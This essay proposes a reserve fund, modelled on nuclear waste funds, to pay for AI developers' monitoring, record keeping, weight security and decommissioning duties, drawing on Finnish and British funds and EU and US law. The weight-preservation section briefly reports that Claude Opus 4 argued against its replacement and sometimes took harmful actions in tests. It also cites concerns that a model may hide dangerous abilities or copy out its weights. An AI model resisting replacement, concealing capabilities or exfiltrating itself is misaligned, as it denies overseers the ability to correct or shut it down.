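# A nuclear-style waste fund for the long-term obligations of AI developers

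## Duties that can outlast the company that owes them

Reactor owners pay into a nuclear waste fund while their plants are earning money. The fund pays for dismantling the plants and disposing of the spent fuel after that income ends. Finland keeps its fund outside both the companies' accounts and the state budget. A similar fund for artificial intelligence would collect money from the companies that develop AI models and hold it for work that may fall due after a model stops bringing in revenue. Part of that work is post-deployment monitoring, which means watching how a released model behaves and is used, and acting on the findings. Another part is model decommissioning, which means withdrawing a model from use and then securely keeping or deleting its records and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it.

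The difficulty in both industries is timing. Finland's oldest power reactor, at Loviisa, came online in 1977, and the plant may operate until the end of 2050, according to Penttinen (2025) in *Nuclear Energy in Finland*. World Nuclear News' *Recommendations made for Finnish waste management* estimates that the country's nuclear waste fund will operate well into the 2100s, until the companies have met their existing obligations. More than a century can therefore pass between the first sale of electricity and the end of the waste work. In that time a company can pay out its profits, sell the business, move into another line or go bankrupt, and most of the customers who benefited will have died.

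### Why a later bill does not bind

Making a company legally liable and billing it when the work falls due works badly if the company will not have the money by then. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings a liability of $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions.

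Suppose a firm spends x on care, and more care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that causes a loss L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But a firm whose assets, y, are smaller than L can never pay more than y. If it is indifferent to risk, and liable for any harm it causes however careful it was, it will minimise x + p(x)y instead. The poorer the firm, the less it gains from taking care, and Shavell proved that below some level of assets it takes none. It may also enter a business that it would have avoided if it had faced the full loss.

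Shavell found a milder effect under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing and so has a stronger reason to take it. This does not help with waste, since a reactor owner must dispose of its spent fuel however well it ran the reactor. Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem either. If the party with $30,000 buys cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne. Below a certain level of assets, even a cautious firm will rationally buy no cover.

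Shavell was writing about accidents, which may never happen. Much the same calculation applies to nuclear waste, which certainly exists but may outlast its owner. Suppose a duty will cost €100 million in forty years, and the company puts its chance of being solvent then at 60 percent, with nothing left over if it fails. Even before discounting for the delay, the company will treat the duty as a €60 million cost when making decisions today. A harsher penalty for non-payment would not help in the 40 percent of cases where the company is insolvent.

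Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", who is never caught. A company that has dissolved before its duties fall due is a little of both, because it has no money and nobody is left to sue. Money for foreseeable duties should therefore be collected while the company still has revenue, and held where creditors cannot claim it if the company later becomes insolvent.

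### Finland's fund in outline

Finland's State Nuclear Waste Management Fund collects money from the organisations responsible for nuclear waste. In 2025 these were Fortum and Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), which run the country's two nuclear power plants, and VTT, a research centre with a small closed reactor. Posiva, which Fortum and TVO own jointly and which will bury their spent fuel, was about to join them. The fund works under the economy ministry but is not part of the state budget (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2018). The ministry's review of the fund's 2025 accounts describes its task as collecting, safekeeping and investing the money that waste work would need if the responsible companies could not do it themselves (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2026). At the end of 2025 the fund's assets for this purpose were about €3.0 billion, which covered the whole estimated cost of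 dealing with the waste produced so far. Solvent companies do the work themselves and pay for it as they go. Posiva (2026), for example, aimed to be ready that year to start final disposal in a repository deep in the bedrock.

Under the Nuclear Energy Act that Finland's parliament passed in 2026 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026), each company pays every year whatever will raise its holding in the fund to a target based on the estimated cost of the work it still has to do. The company must also give the state securities, meaning guarantees, insurance or pledged assets that the state can call on if the company misses a payment. According to World Nuclear News' *Finland's waste fund grows to €2.4 billion* (2015), the government was already setting the charges each year from each company's assessed liabilities, and a company's investments in final disposal reduced its share.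 People often describe the arrangement as a charge on electricity, although the payments are not set per kilowatt-hour. An older World Nuclear News report, *Finnish waste fund continues to grow*, puts the charges at about 10 percent of the cost of producing nuclear electricity.

Two facts in the accounts of Finland's nuclear waste fund suggest that its fees are not a charge on electricity. VTT pays into the fund, although its only reactor was a 250-kilowatt research machine that shut down in 2015. And in 2025 the fund was returning surpluses while the power reactors were still running. Output affects the fees only indirectly, because a reactor that runs for longer leaves more waste to deal with. Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund is closer to the popular idea of a charge on electricity, since its fees depend mostly on the nuclear energy delivered. The distinction matters for AI because a model that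 its developer has withdrawn has no sales left to charge, though it may still need work.

### Whether AI developers will last

Finland asks for this money from companies with a plant that may earn money for another 25 years. AI developers have no comparable asset. The two best-known independent developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that the two companies may never be sustainably profitable.

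Schneier and Sanders argue that a leading model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so the developer has very little time to earn back the cost. They add that business customers are learning to use fewer tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge for their models. The best models behave much alike, which pushes prices down. Open-source and Chinese competitors, only a few months behind, give away the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the business would be profitable even without the cost of training.

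The same essay also contains much of the case that the companies will survive. Use of their products is growing at what Schneier and Sanders call a staggering rate, and the companies employ remarkably talented researchers. A successful listing would bring in a great deal of capital. If the markets did turn, the state might step in, as Schneier and Sanders want it to. They propose that the United States turn both companies into public agencies, with the research run like the national laboratories and the computing run like a water or power utility. Such a rescue would transfer any outstanding duties to the state, but it would also leave taxpayers with the cost, which a waste fund is meant to prevent.

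The essay is thin evidence that the two companies will fail. It is an opinion piece with no revenue or loss figures for either company, and its authors concede that the timeline is unclear. But the argument for a reserve doesn't depend on a crash, or on these two companies in particular. A firm with a 2 percent chance of failing in any given year, which most investors would consider fairly safe, has about a 45 percent chance of failing within thirty years. If its duties last only two or three years, the same firm will very probably still be there to carry them out, and the case for a reserve is much weaker. The need for a reserve therefore depends at least as much on how long AI developers' duties last as on how sound their finances look today.

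A company can also survive but stop doing the work. Over about a decade, more than 350 blind people received the Argus II, a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight Medical Products that gave them a crude kind of artificial vision. In 2019 the company wrote to its patients that it would phase out the device and concentrate on brain implants for blindness. It also assured them that it would maintain full customer service, according to *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software* in Becker's Hospital Review. Financial trouble then nearly put the company out of business, and it later planned to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants. By then, Fierce Biotech reported, patients could no longer get upgrades or repairs.

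Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris brought the story to light in an investigation for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In the opening of their article, which Science Friday carries, a patient named Barbara Campbell is changing trains in a New York subway station when she hears a few beeps. Her implant has powered down, and the patches of light and dark she had been seeing for four years vanish. Without repairs, a breakdown like hers is likely to be permanent.

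Second Sight came close to bankruptcy but was not liquidated, so a reserve that opened only on formal insolvency would not have helped its patients. No separate money backed the assurance of continued service, so it depended on the company's own cash. Money alone might not have been enough either, because someone else would have needed the designs, parts and skill to repair the devices. The comparison with AI is limited, since an implant sits in the body of a known patient, while the people who would benefit from monitoring an old AI model may never have heard of it. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg uses the case to ask what responsibility a company has to maintain devices that become part of people. That question is even more open for most AI models, because it is less clear what the developer promised and to whom.

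### The proposal for AI

Sara Eson, who draws the parallel between nuclear waste and AI, used to work for SKB, the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste on behalf of the industry. *What Fälldin Knew*, an essay Eson wrote as saraeson, with a postscript from April 2026, begins with Torbjörn Fälldin, who was elected Swedish prime minister in 1976 partly on a promise to phase out nuclear power. A 1977 law made new reactors conditional on proof of a safe way to deal with their waste, and many in the industry saw it as an attempt to block new reactors. Some thirty years later, a senior colleague at SKB told Eson over dinner that the demand had been the making of the industry, because the effort to meet it produced a disposal method, interim storage and eventually an application to build a repository. This is one insider's reading of the history, but it answers the complaint that such conditions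 only ever hold a technology back.

Eson similarly wants AI companies to show, before they expand, how they will meet the obligations they leave behind. The cost should be part of production costs, grow with deployment, and remain when a developer retires a model or reorganises. The proposal follows the Swedish fund, which charges a fee per kilowatt-hour, rather than the Finnish one.

Eson also considers costs beyond monitoring and decommissioning. The examples include a hiring algorithm that quietly filters out applicants from certain postcodes, a ranking system that spreads divisive political content because it holds people's attention, and a logistics firm that automates its workers' jobs and leaves the town to deal with the unemployment. The essay does not work out a proposal for a fund, and it specifies no rate, list of payers, body to hold the money or rule for spending it.

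Eson addresses the most practical objection, that nuclear waste is physical and measurable while the harm from an algorithm is diffuse. Eson replies that carbon pricing and packaging fees also put a number on diffuse harm, and that "the metric will be imperfect". An imperfect metric may be good enough for a tax, which can be useful even if it is only roughly right, but it is a bigger problem for a reserve, which must hold enough money when somebody needs it. A fund limited to specific tasks would avoid much of this difficulty, because an accountant can estimate the cost of storing a set of weights securely for twenty years or paying a small team to keep reading incident reports. However, such a fund would leave out most of the social damage that prompted Eson to write.

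## What AI developers may owe after a model is released or withdrawn

A reserve can pay only for work that someone has listed in advance. A nuclear company's list is fairly short: dismantle the plant and dispose of the waste. AI developers have no agreed list, and the duties they may owe are not equally binding. Some are required by law, although a few of these take effect only in 2027 or 2028. Some are promises that a company has made about its own models and could take back. Others exist only as proposals in research papers.

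Most of the binding duties come from the European Union's AI Act, which has separate rules for AI products and for the models inside them. A high-risk system is a product whose use could threaten people's health, safety or rights. A general-purpose model with systemic risk is one capable enough to cause widespread harm whatever people use it for, and the Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) gives the example of a program that evaluates job candidates. The program is high-risk because of its use, and the model underneath may pose systemic risks already during training. The US states of California and New York have passed laws on "frontier" developers, which train the most advanced models.

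| Duty | Standing | How long it lasts | If the developer no longer exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a high-risk system | EU law, with the underlying requirements starting in December 2027 | The system's lifetime | No provider is left to do it |
| Monitoring a model with systemic risk | EU law, with details in a voluntary code | The model's life cycle | No provider is left to do it |
| Reporting serious incidents | EU and California law; New York law from January 2027 | No fixed end | Others can report, but without the developer's logs |
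| Fixing or withdrawing a model | EU law and code; a broader duty to patch is a proposal | Until the risk is acceptable or the model is off the market | Stops |
| Helping users move to another model | Company promise | At least 60 days' notice at Anthropic | Promise ends |
| Keeping records | EU law and code | 10 years from release; at least 5 for incident records | EU states must make rules for high-risk systems |
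| Guarding weights | EU law and code | Until publication, secure deletion or the arrival of a stronger open model | Stops |
| Preserving weights | Anthropic's promise | At least the company's lifetime | Promise ends |
| Repairing after-effects in organisations that used a system | Proposal | No fixed end | Falls to the organisation |

### Monitoring and incident reports

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires the provider to work from a written plan and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template. Article 72 does not define "lifetime". A hospital might run a diagnostic tool on its own servers for years after the vendor closed, with no provider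 left to collect the data.

The requirements behind this monitoring do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. This amending regulation is now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026. Those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product have until 2 August 2028. A system that reaches the market before the rules apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A fund tied only to this monitoring duty would therefore leave out many of the systems now in use.

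Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

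Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The experts who led the drafting put that number at about 5 to 15, in a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, which could greatly increase the number of companies paying into a fund.

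Under the code, providers learn how a released model behaves from sources such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is about as safe as one they have already shown to be safe. The routine work shrinks as a model ages. A provider must send the AI Office a new risk report every six months only while the model is among its most capable on the market, and even then there are exceptions. After that, it must update the report only if something, such as an incident, seriously undermines the original case for the model's safety.

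The deadlines are much tighter after an incident. A provider has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines run from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement, however old the model is.

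California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the amended New York law closely follows it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that count, including an injury caused by loss of control over a model and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, the report need only include the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

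Internal use matters because a company can keep using a model after withdrawing it from the market. Californian developers must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. They must also review their safety frameworks every year and describe in them how they protect unreleased model weights, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

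New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The largest developers must publish a risk framework and follow it, as Davis Polk explains. The state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). State duties may be an unreliable basis for a fund, since the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace the states' laws.

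Some incident reporting would continue after a developer shut down. California's emergency office must run a channel for the public to report incidents, and users in Europe could still write to the AI Office. But outsiders could rarely explain what went wrong without the developer's logs and staff. The code requires companies to allocate people, money and computing power to managing risk, but this is an annual budget that a company in trouble can cut.

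### Fixing or withdrawing a model

A provider that follows the code may keep a model on the market only while it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If it no longer does, or soon may not, it must add protections, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and then reassess the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and its powers include recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

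A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on servers it controls by refusing further requests, which leaves nothing in use to repair. Fixing a model while people still use it takes much more, because it requires engineers who understand the model, computing power and new tests. The duty to fix a closed model therefore need not outlast the product. If the company failed, somebody would need to switch the model off and make sure it stayed off, which is a far smaller job than maintaining it.

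Kierans and colleagues would go further than the code. Their model is cybersecurity, where liability rests on continuous monitoring, coordinated disclosure of faults and a developer's duty to patch them. They also argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as by what is customary. Their example is a 1932 ruling that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one.

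By the same reasoning, a court might find that a developer should have kept watching an old model, even if no competitor did so. The argument is plausible, but for AI developers it is still a prediction about what courts will do. Such a duty would not replace a fund, because a developer that had run out of money still could not pay a judgment against it.

### Users who depend on a retired model

None of the rules above gives customers a right to go on using a model. Each developer decides what to offer them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for software developers, promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. The page also names a replacement and shows customers how to find which of their programs still use the old model. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail.

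Sixty days' notice is the minimum, and it has become the norm. Claude Opus 3 had about six months' notice in 2025, but all five retirement announcements from 2026 on the page gave 60 to 62 days. Models also have short commercial lives. Claude Opus 4.1, which has the date 5 August 2025 in its name, retired exactly a year later. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027, and Claude Opus 5.5 until at least 22 September 2027. Models can stay available past these dates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in December 2026, although its earliest retirement date had passed in October.

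A model can remain in use after Anthropic retires it on its own platforms. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates. Anthropic also made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model in Anthropic's chat service, and software developers can apply for access. Anthropic would like to do the same for every model but has not promised to, and the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A retired model still needs monitoring if thousands of people can use it.

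Other developers seem to have promised less. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that Anthropic's commitments went beyond anything he had seen from another laboratory, though this was one commentator's impression in late 2025. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5 and quickly restored it in response to a public outcry, but a bankrupt developer could not have done the same.

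When a maker of retinal implants stopped supporting them, the blind patients who used them had no substitute. Most users of a retired chatbot, by contrast, can switch to another within weeks, so they have a weaker claim on a reserve. An organisation that has built a medical or industrial process around one model has a stronger claim, because it must test every replacement. In such cases a fund could pay for a few extra months of service, whose cost would be much easier to estimate than that of indefinite support.

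### Keeping records

Record keeping has the clearest end date of these duties, and it is the one where EU law expressly addresses bankruptcy. The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation, quality-management records and certificates available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each EU country must also decide how the documents will stay available if a provider on its territory, or a foreign provider's representative there, goes bankrupt or stops operating before the ten years end. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, and it applies from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the other requirements for high-risk systems.

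The bankruptcy rule covers only documents, not monitoring, repairs or model weights. It also does not specify who pays, so one country could bill the insolvent company's estate while another used taxpayers' money. It is still a useful precedent, because EU legislators have accepted that one duty should continue after the company that owed it has failed.

The code also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep, for ten years after release, descriptions of the model's architecture, its tests and results, and its safety measures. Anthropic would therefore have to keep its file on Claude Opus 4.1 until about August 2035, nine years after the model stopped earning money on the company's own platforms. Providers must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later, so an incident late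 in a model's life could extend the duty well beyond the ten years.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

A model's weights still exist after it is retired. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers all models put to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes this as a small and low-cost first step. Before retiring a model, the company also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses. Anthropic stores the interview with the weights but does not promise to act on those preferences.

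Anthropic's practical reasons for keeping model weights are that some users value a particular model and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. It also has a safety reason. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the testers left it no ethical way to resist. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if their weights survive. The reason it considers most speculative is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Mowshowitz quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who dismisses this welfare argument as science fiction but fully supports archiving weights.

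In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, and a capable model may hide them. If somebody discovers that a model already in use for months can help to build biological weapons, the developer must be able to shut it down at once. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Haggstrom even suggests that data centres should have sprinklers filled with petrol. He also rejects the safety argument for preservation, arguing that if people must adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI model, they should not have built and released it.

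His scenario is a strong argument against an unconditional promise, and Anthropic's announcement has no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. It is a weaker argument against keeping weights as a general rule. Deletion is irreversible and would destroy evidence that investigators might need, since they often have to rerun a model to find out why it caused harm. A reader of Haggstrom's essay proposed a compromise: store the dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, let safety researchers study it for a limited period, and then delete it. That would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, and only if somebody kept paying for the security. A company close to bankruptcy may be the worst guardian, because it is short of money and losing security staff.

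The EU code requires a provider to protect a model's weights until it publishes them or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing something weaker than what is already public. But if open models are only a few months behind closed ones, as Schneier and Sanders wrote, many closed models will become exempt within a year or so of release, some of them before their developers retire them. The code has no explicit rule for the harder case of a model that is weaker overall but unusually capable in one dangerous field.

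An AI developer can cheaply end its duty to guard a model's weights by deleting them, but a reactor owner cannot delete spent nuclear fuel. If a fund charged companies for each set of weights they had to guard, they could lower the bill by deleting old models, including those that researchers most wanted to keep. The fund's rules would therefore have to separate the duty to guard weights while they exist from any duty to preserve them. The only basis for a duty to preserve is Anthropic's own promise, which would lapse if the company closed. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could commit to having others take over the weights in that case.

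### Why nobody can recall open weights

Some people asked Anthropic to publish its old models instead of storing them. Publication would spare the company the cost of guarding the weights, but nobody could reverse it. Anyone who downloads open weights can run them, alter them and pass them on without contacting the developer. If the developer closes the download page, people can still get the weights elsewhere, and deleting its own copy doesn't affect the others. Mowshowitz opposes publication partly because it would reveal trade secrets and might be bad for the models themselves, if their welfare matters.

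A developer cannot decommission a model once its weights are open. EU legislators have made some allowance for this in the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Its introductory text says that developers must take reasonable corrective measures when users get around the safeguards, and that what is reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system, for example as open source. The passage applies only to this ban, so it is not a general rule for open weights.

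The developer can still watch public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, and report the incidents it finds. It can keep the test results and technical records, warn users about newly discovered faults, and release a corrected version, although nobody has to install it. The code also mentions giving other people tools to reduce the risks, which could include software that detects a model's output. The strongest precaution comes before publication, and the code's examples include giving vetted users access first and holding back the weights while the developer learns how people use the model.

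Developers that release a model's weights openly could have the longest monitoring duty, because copies can keep running indefinitely. The need for a fund is clearer for an open model than for a closed one, which a liquidator can switch off. But monitoring an old model becomes less useful as stronger free models replace it. A fund might do better to pay for monitoring open models as a group, for a fixed number of years after each release, than to promise to track every copy.

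### What remains in the organisations that used a system

Withdrawing a system may not undo its effects on the people and institutions that relied on it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that AI governance concentrates on systems in operation and treats shutdown as a technical matter. The paper's name for what is left is "AI debris", and it sorts this into six types, each with a question that an auditor could try to answer:

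- **Capability:** could staff still do the job competently without the system?
- **Data:** do current records contain classifications that the system produced?
- **Procedure:** does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist?
- **Accountability:** can the institution name someone responsible for putting things right?
- **Equity:** are particular people still suffering from past decisions?
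- **Legitimacy:** do outsiders still distrust the institution?

The mechanisms are believable. If a fraud-detection system wrongly marks a family as suspicious, the mark can stay in a database and influence a later decision by a person or another program. Workers who have relied on a system for years may also lose the skill to do without it. Frimpong offers two supporting cases, one much stronger than the other.

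Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental recruiting tool that gave job applicants one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of mostly male hiring, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project. No independent account shows whether the tool affected the company's hiring afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence is an inference. Frimpong still considers the lack of information significant because it shows how little anyone documents after a shutdown. That is a fair complaint about record keeping, but it isn't evidence of lasting effects, because the record would look the same if there were none.

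The Dutch case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, treating dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases, and the government resigned in January 2021. These harms lasted long after the algorithm stopped, but the algorithm and the officials who acted on it caused them while the system was running. The case offers little evidence that workflows, records or staff skills stayed distorted afterwards. It does show that injured people can wait years for redress, a problem with official injustice that long predates AI.

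Frimpong proposes a protocol for shutting a system down, from defining what triggers a withdrawal to archiving the lessons. In between, the organisation preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, checks its databases for contaminated records, keeps a channel open for appeals and names an officer responsible for the remaining risks. The main weakness, as Frimpong acknowledges, is that organisations would be producing evidence against themselves. Frimpong therefore expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers insist on it and the law gives some protection to those who report their failures honestly.

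Some of these tasks, such as preserving logs, auditing a database and running an appeals office for a few years, would suit a reserve. They have a definite scope, and a vendor's bankruptcy could leave its customers unable to do the parts that need the vendor's records. However, most of the work is the responsibility of the organisation that used the system, which in the Dutch case was part of the state. The state could afford to compensate the families, yet by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments.

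## Estimating the future cost

A fund for AI developers' duties would need an equivalent of Finland's assessed liability, the official estimate of what a company's outstanding duties will cost. If that estimate is too low, the fund will run short even if every company pays on time.

### How Finland arrives at a figure

Finnish companies have made these estimates under much the same rules for almost forty years. The old Nuclear Energy Act took effect in March 1988, according to Talousvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), the parliamentary commerce committee's report on the bill to replace it. The new act largely keeps the old rules on paying for waste. Under the bill, the new act would start on 1 January 2027, so the figures that companies and the ministry agreed in 2025 are based on the old act.

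Under the text that Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, passed in June 2026, a company's assessed liability must be based on the cost of the steps in its approved waste plan. The company must count the costs of burying spent fuel, disposing of contaminated parts of a plant that is still running, and keeping an organisation going to do the work, as well as the official supervision it will have to pay for.

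Every three years the company sends the economy ministry its estimates for the current year and the next two, with preliminary figures for the two years after that. It also reports what waste work it has done since the last round and how this has changed the amount outstanding. A company that is new to the system, or that has started to dismantle its plants and close its repository, must submit estimates every year. If a company ignores a reminder, the ministry must obtain an estimate from an independent expert.

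The company must use reliable prices and raise its estimate by a reasonable amount to account for uncertainty. The act does not define "reasonable", but if offers for a job range from €80 million to €120 million, the company should presumably enter more than the midpoint. The estimate for dismantling the Loviisa plant includes a 10 percent allowance for unexpected costs, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's twelve-country comparison, *Ensuring the Adequacy of Funding Arrangements for Decommissioning and Radioactive Waste Management* (2021).

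When a company submits its first estimate, the ministry checks the prices, the arithmetic and whether the estimate fits the approved plan before it accepts the method. At the end of every third year, the ministry confirms the liabilities and sets the fund targets for the next three years. It can revise the figures between these reviews, for example if the company falls behind on its waste work or starts to produce more waste.

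When the estimated liability rises sharply, the ministry may phase the increase into the company's fund target. If the liability is 20 to 25 percent above the preliminary figure, the ministry may leave part of the rise out of the targets for the next two years. It may do the same for a rise of €20 million to €100 million if that is better for the company. A company does not get this relief if its liability rose because it did much less waste work than planned. After an exceptional event, or for another special reason, the ministry may spread a larger rise over up to five years in equal steps. Spread over five years, a rise of €400 million would increase the target by €80 million a year. In the meantime, the company must provide securities to cover the postponed part, plus a margin of 10 percent of the whole liability.

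The company that pays also makes the first estimate, so it has a financial reason to estimate low. The ministry has to consult the radiation safety authority and an organisation with expertise in estimating such costs. Even so, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that nobody outside the system reviewed the method used to calculate the liability. This problem would be worse for an AI regulator, because it would know much less than the developer about what the work involves.

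### Whether to count on investment returns

Money that a fund will not need for decades can earn a return until then. Many funds therefore discount their future costs, which means replacing each cost with the smaller sum that should grow to meet it by the time it is due. Over long periods, discounting can greatly reduce the sum needed today. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's example, a company that must pay $10 billion in fifty years needs less than a quarter of that today if it discounts at 3 percent a year. If the payment is due in 2100 and the company discounts at 5 percent, it needs only 2 percent of the $10 billion.

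Finland does not discount future costs when calculating a nuclear operator's legal liability. Fortum, which owns the Loviisa plant, reports both an undiscounted and a discounted figure in its *Financials 2025*. Its legal liability at the end of 2025 was €1,290 million, without discounting. Accounting standards require a discounted figure on the balance sheet, which was €1,153 million. The discounted figure rises as the payments get closer, which by itself added €31 million in 2025.

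The legal liability is also calculated as if dismantling will begin at the start of the following year, although Loviisa may run until 2050. The fund should therefore have enough money if the plant closes unexpectedly. The same assumption would suit AI developers, since nobody can predict when one might fail.

A discount rate is safe only if the fund earns that return. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists after-inflation rates from minus 0.9 percent in Slovakia to 2.6 percent in France, and says the choices "seem to some degree quite arbitrary". In March 2020, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded slightly less than zero after inflation. When Belgium and Switzerland reviewed their assumptions, their nuclear companies had to provide billions of euros more. An AI developer might not survive a similar increase in what it owed.

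### How the British estimate grew

Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund relies on investment growth to meet a cost estimate that keeps rising. The government set up the fund in 1996 to pay for closing eight nuclear power stations, which EDF Energy now owns, and guarantees to cover any shortfall.

By March 2021 EDF Energy estimated that closing all eight stations would cost £23.5 billion, undiscounted. *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that the estimate had almost doubled since 2004–05, after inflation. The fund held £14.8 billion, and its trustees expected investment growth over many decades to supply the rest. Under Finland's rule the fund would have needed the full £23.5 billion, or securities for the difference.

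Taxpayers had already begun to fill the gap, with £5.07 billion in July 2020 and another £5.61 billion in March 2022, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025). The first payment followed a rise of more than £2 billion in the estimated cost and a long run of poor returns. The second was needed mainly because of an increase in the corporation tax that the fund pays, which even a careful engineering estimate would not have included.

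The fund held £20.7 billion in March 2025 and had paid out £2.4 billion since it began. The two top-ups together equal about half of what it holds. Its chair writes that whether the money is enough "will depend significantly on the emerging nature of those costs", over which the fund has no direct control. Final clearance of the sites should take more than a hundred years from the end of generation.

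EDF Energy estimated that removing the fuel from the seven gas-cooled stations would cost between £3.1 billion and £8.0 billion, depending largely on how quickly the work could safely be done. A station that has stopped generating but still contains fuel costs about £140 million a year to manage. Once the fuel is gone, the annual cost falls to between £25 million and £35 million, so each year of delay at one station adds more than £100 million.

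Unplanned closures are especially expensive. Dungeness B shut early because of a fault in its reactor core, before plans for removing the fuel were ready. The National Audit Office reported that this might cost the fund an extra £0.5 billion to £1.0 billion. A sudden bankruptcy at an AI developer could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because guards and servers would keep costing money while somebody decided what to do with the models.

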